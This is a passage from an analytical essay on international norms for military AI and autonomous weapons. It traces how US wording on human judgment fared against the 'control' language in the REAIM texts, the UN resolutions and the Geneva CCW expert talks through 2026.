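The declaration uses "should" throughout, and nobody inspects whether the governments that endorsed it follow it. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes the declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, not a binding treaty or a detailed framework for regulation.

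The United States changed the declaration's text between February and November. It removed a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The first version also called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", while the final one mentions only appropriate care. The United States had therefore dropped the Directive's central phrase before other states endorsed the final text.

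Most endorsements of the declaration came in its first month. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute. The South China Morning Post reported 45 two weeks later, most of them American partners and allies, and Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* gave 47 by late November. The total passed fifty in 2024 but did not include China or Russia.

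The declaration's main followers were governments that already consulted the United States on defence, and it contained little that a careful army would not do anyway. For example, an army already has reason to test a new weapon, because a faulty one may kill its own soldiers. The adoptions are therefore weaker evidence of a small cascade than they appear.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The United States launched its declaration at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted jointly with South Korea. The participants agreed on a separate "call to action", so from the start there were two sets of non-binding principles, and the United States had written only one of them.

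| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American Political Declaration, November 2023 | 47 by the end of the month | Author | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

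The Hague text was general enough for both the United States and China to endorse. The Seoul blueprint was more specific, and it addressed human control over nuclear weapons, which the Americans had dropped from their declaration. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint. The hosts had not invited Russia to The Hague.

Of the 85 countries that met in A Coruña, Spain, 35 signed a document with twenty principles. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* lists Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. The American declaration covers nearly all of these points.

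The fall from about sixty to 35 could mean that other governments followed the United States in not signing. According to the same report, uncertainty about relations between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. But Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing the text's more concrete policies. Both reasons probably contributed. Several of the closest American allies still signed without the United States.

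### The General Assembly and the Geneva talks

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the REAIM summits, also proposed a resolution on military AI at the UN. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with the United States voting in favor.

The United States first supported and later opposed a separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. It voted for the first one in December 2023, when 152 states were in favour and four against. It voted against the latest resolution in 2025 and again in October 2026, when Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against and 163 states voted in favour (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). A new administration had taken office in between, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. The first mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect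 governments' views, while the 2026 one called for negotiations on rules.

General Assembly resolutions don't bind anyone. Governments discuss possible binding rules mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to draft the "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore write the content of a treaty without deciding whether to have a treaty.

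The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other autonomous weapons it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should ensure this by limiting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and there should be a way to deactivate it in time or have it disable itself.

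The United States objected to the word "control". In March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The delegation argued that existing law does not require human control and that such a standard could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. Its wording would have moved the test from the weapon to the commander's state of mind, so a commander who acted carefully and in good faith could have met it while using a weapon whose effects he couldn't limit.

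The group adopted its final report by consensus in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report affirms the need for human control and judgment to comply with international law. The word the Americans had refused in March survived, but Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts elsewhere. The report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons or ethical considerations, which were both in the December draft. It also omits predictability and reliability, and covers only the laws of war rather than all international law.

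Two months later, the Convention's review conference had to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules for such weapons. After a week of talks ending on 21 November 2026, governments agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument within two years (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, though advocacy groups attributed most of the obstruction that week to Russia.

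Under the new mandate, the experts will also recommend whether to make the instrument a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, therefore argued that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity.

### Whose words survived?

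American ideas may have outlasted American leadership, because they remain in texts that the United States no longer leads or signs. Alternatively, states that wanted a treaty may have used the softer norm as a step towards rules the United States opposes. The wording of the texts helps to decide between these interpretations.

| Text | What it requires of humans | American position |
|---|---|---|
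| Directive 3000.09 (2012 and 2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Author |
| Political Declaration, final version (2023) | "Appropriate care", and training for "context-informed judgments" | Author |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Objected to "control" |
| A Coruña declaration (February 2026) | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | Did not sign |
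| Geneva final report (September 2026) | Human control and judgment, to comply with the law | Joined the consensus |

The phrase in the Geneva draft seems to combine the two rival formulas. "Judgement" and the idea that the right amount depends on context match the American position, and "control" comes from the other side. The draft's practical measures resemble American ones more closely. It calls for understandable interfaces between humans and machines, training and clear procedures to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". The Directive has used that expression since 2012 for attacks on targets the operators did not mean to hit, and it prescribes much the same remedies. As with the phrases from European competition law, drafters are unlikely to have arrived at this combination by chance.

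But some of the shared wording is older than the American declaration. The declaration calls for the use of military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Almost the same words appear in the eleven guiding principles that the Geneva experts agreed in 2019, four years earlier. American diplomats helped to negotiate those principles, as did many others. The declaration was repeating a common text on this point, which makes it hard to credit the United States when the words reappear at A Coruña.

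American language therefore remains mostly in the rules on engineering, training and command. The United States could not keep its preferred wording on the main question, what humans must be able to do, even in a report it could have blocked.

The evidence that states used a non-binding text as a step towards a treaty comes from Geneva. In September 2025, 42 countries declared that the experts' draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 members of the Convention, about 55% of the total. Just before the review conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) presented the same non-binding elements as a clear path to a protocol.

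Reluctant governments anticipated this. An unofficial United Nations transcript records Türkiye's delegate accepting the September text only on the understanding that "control" and "human judgment" created no new legal standard. She added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, which suggests that others were treating it as one.

The American declaration played little part in this strategy. Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed it and later joined the proposal for negotiations, so endorsing a soft norm didn't satisfy them. But Austria and Brazil had been calling for a treaty since 2018, years before the declaration. A week after Jenkins's speech in The Hague, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and demanded a binding instrument that would preserve meaningful human control. This resembles Acharya's norm subsidiarity, since weaker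 states were making their own rule despite resistance from the major military powers. The weaker states would probably have done this without the American declaration.

So the two interpretations describe different parts of the same document. The United States supplied much of the detail, while the demand for control came from its opponents. Whether the result becomes law is still undecided. If the military powers keep blocking a protocol, treaty supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. They could write a stronger rule that way, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

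### Why rivals are hard to lead

The EU can withhold access to its market or its data, but the United States had no comparable sanction against a government that rejected its norms for military AI. It could in theory have made arms sales or joint exercises conditional on accepting those norms, but that would have put pressure on allies, most of whom had already accepted them, and not on China or Russia, which buy no American weapons.

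Their adoption matters more than anyone else's. American planners could safely show more restraint if China endorsed a limit on autonomous weapons and kept to it, whereas they would learn little about the threats they face from Portugal's endorsement. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described this as a "prisoner's dilemma". Two rivals may both be safer if neither deploys weapons that are hard to control, but each gains an advantage by deploying them while the other holds back. Each therefore has a reason to deploy them, whatever it expects the other to do.

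States usually try to resolve such a dilemma through verification, but that works badly here. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a drone under remote control may look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Even a binding treaty would have this problem, which gives the military powers both a reason to distrust a treaty and a convenient excuse to avoid one.

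Rivals can still accept the same norm when both would lose by breaking it. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar principle. Neither government can verify the other's promise, but neither would want a faulty program to start a nuclear war. China also accepted the principle in direct talks between equals, without joining an American list of followers, and that difference may have mattered to it as much as the content.

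These conditions limit diffusion whether or not anyone has copied the leader. They also suggest that the number of endorsing states is a weaker measure of influence here than in the other cases, because the easiest governments to recruit are those whose behaviour the norm changes least.

### Military AI on the four measures

Around fifty states endorsed the American declaration, and some of the Directive's vocabulary appeared in a Geneva report that the Convention's members accepted by consensus. This reach is considerable on paper but much smaller if one counts only states that changed what their armed forces do, and it does not include China or Russia.

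All the states that endorsed the declaration took it directly from the United States. The REAIM and Geneva texts have several authors, and the Netherlands has at least as good a claim as the United States to have linked them, since it co-founded the REAIM summits and chaired the Geneva experts from 2024 to 2026. It gained that position by convening others, without needing to copy the American rules first.

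Few states have followed the later American changes. Some may have stayed away from the A Coruña declaration because the United States did, but Britain, Canada and South Korea signed it. Only four other states voted with the United States against the October 2026 resolution, and none is known for taking its rules on military AI from Washington. The United States lost followers when it made its decisions of 2025 and 2026, not when many states endorsed its declaration in 2023.

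Neither the United States nor anyone else has authority over how other armies interpret "judgment" or "control", because no court or inspectorate exists to rule on the terms. Türkiye's reading of the Geneva report is close to the American one, though it serves Türkiye's own interests as a major producer of armed drones. In Geneva, Washington can still remove provisions it dislikes by threatening to withhold consensus, but Russia has the same power.
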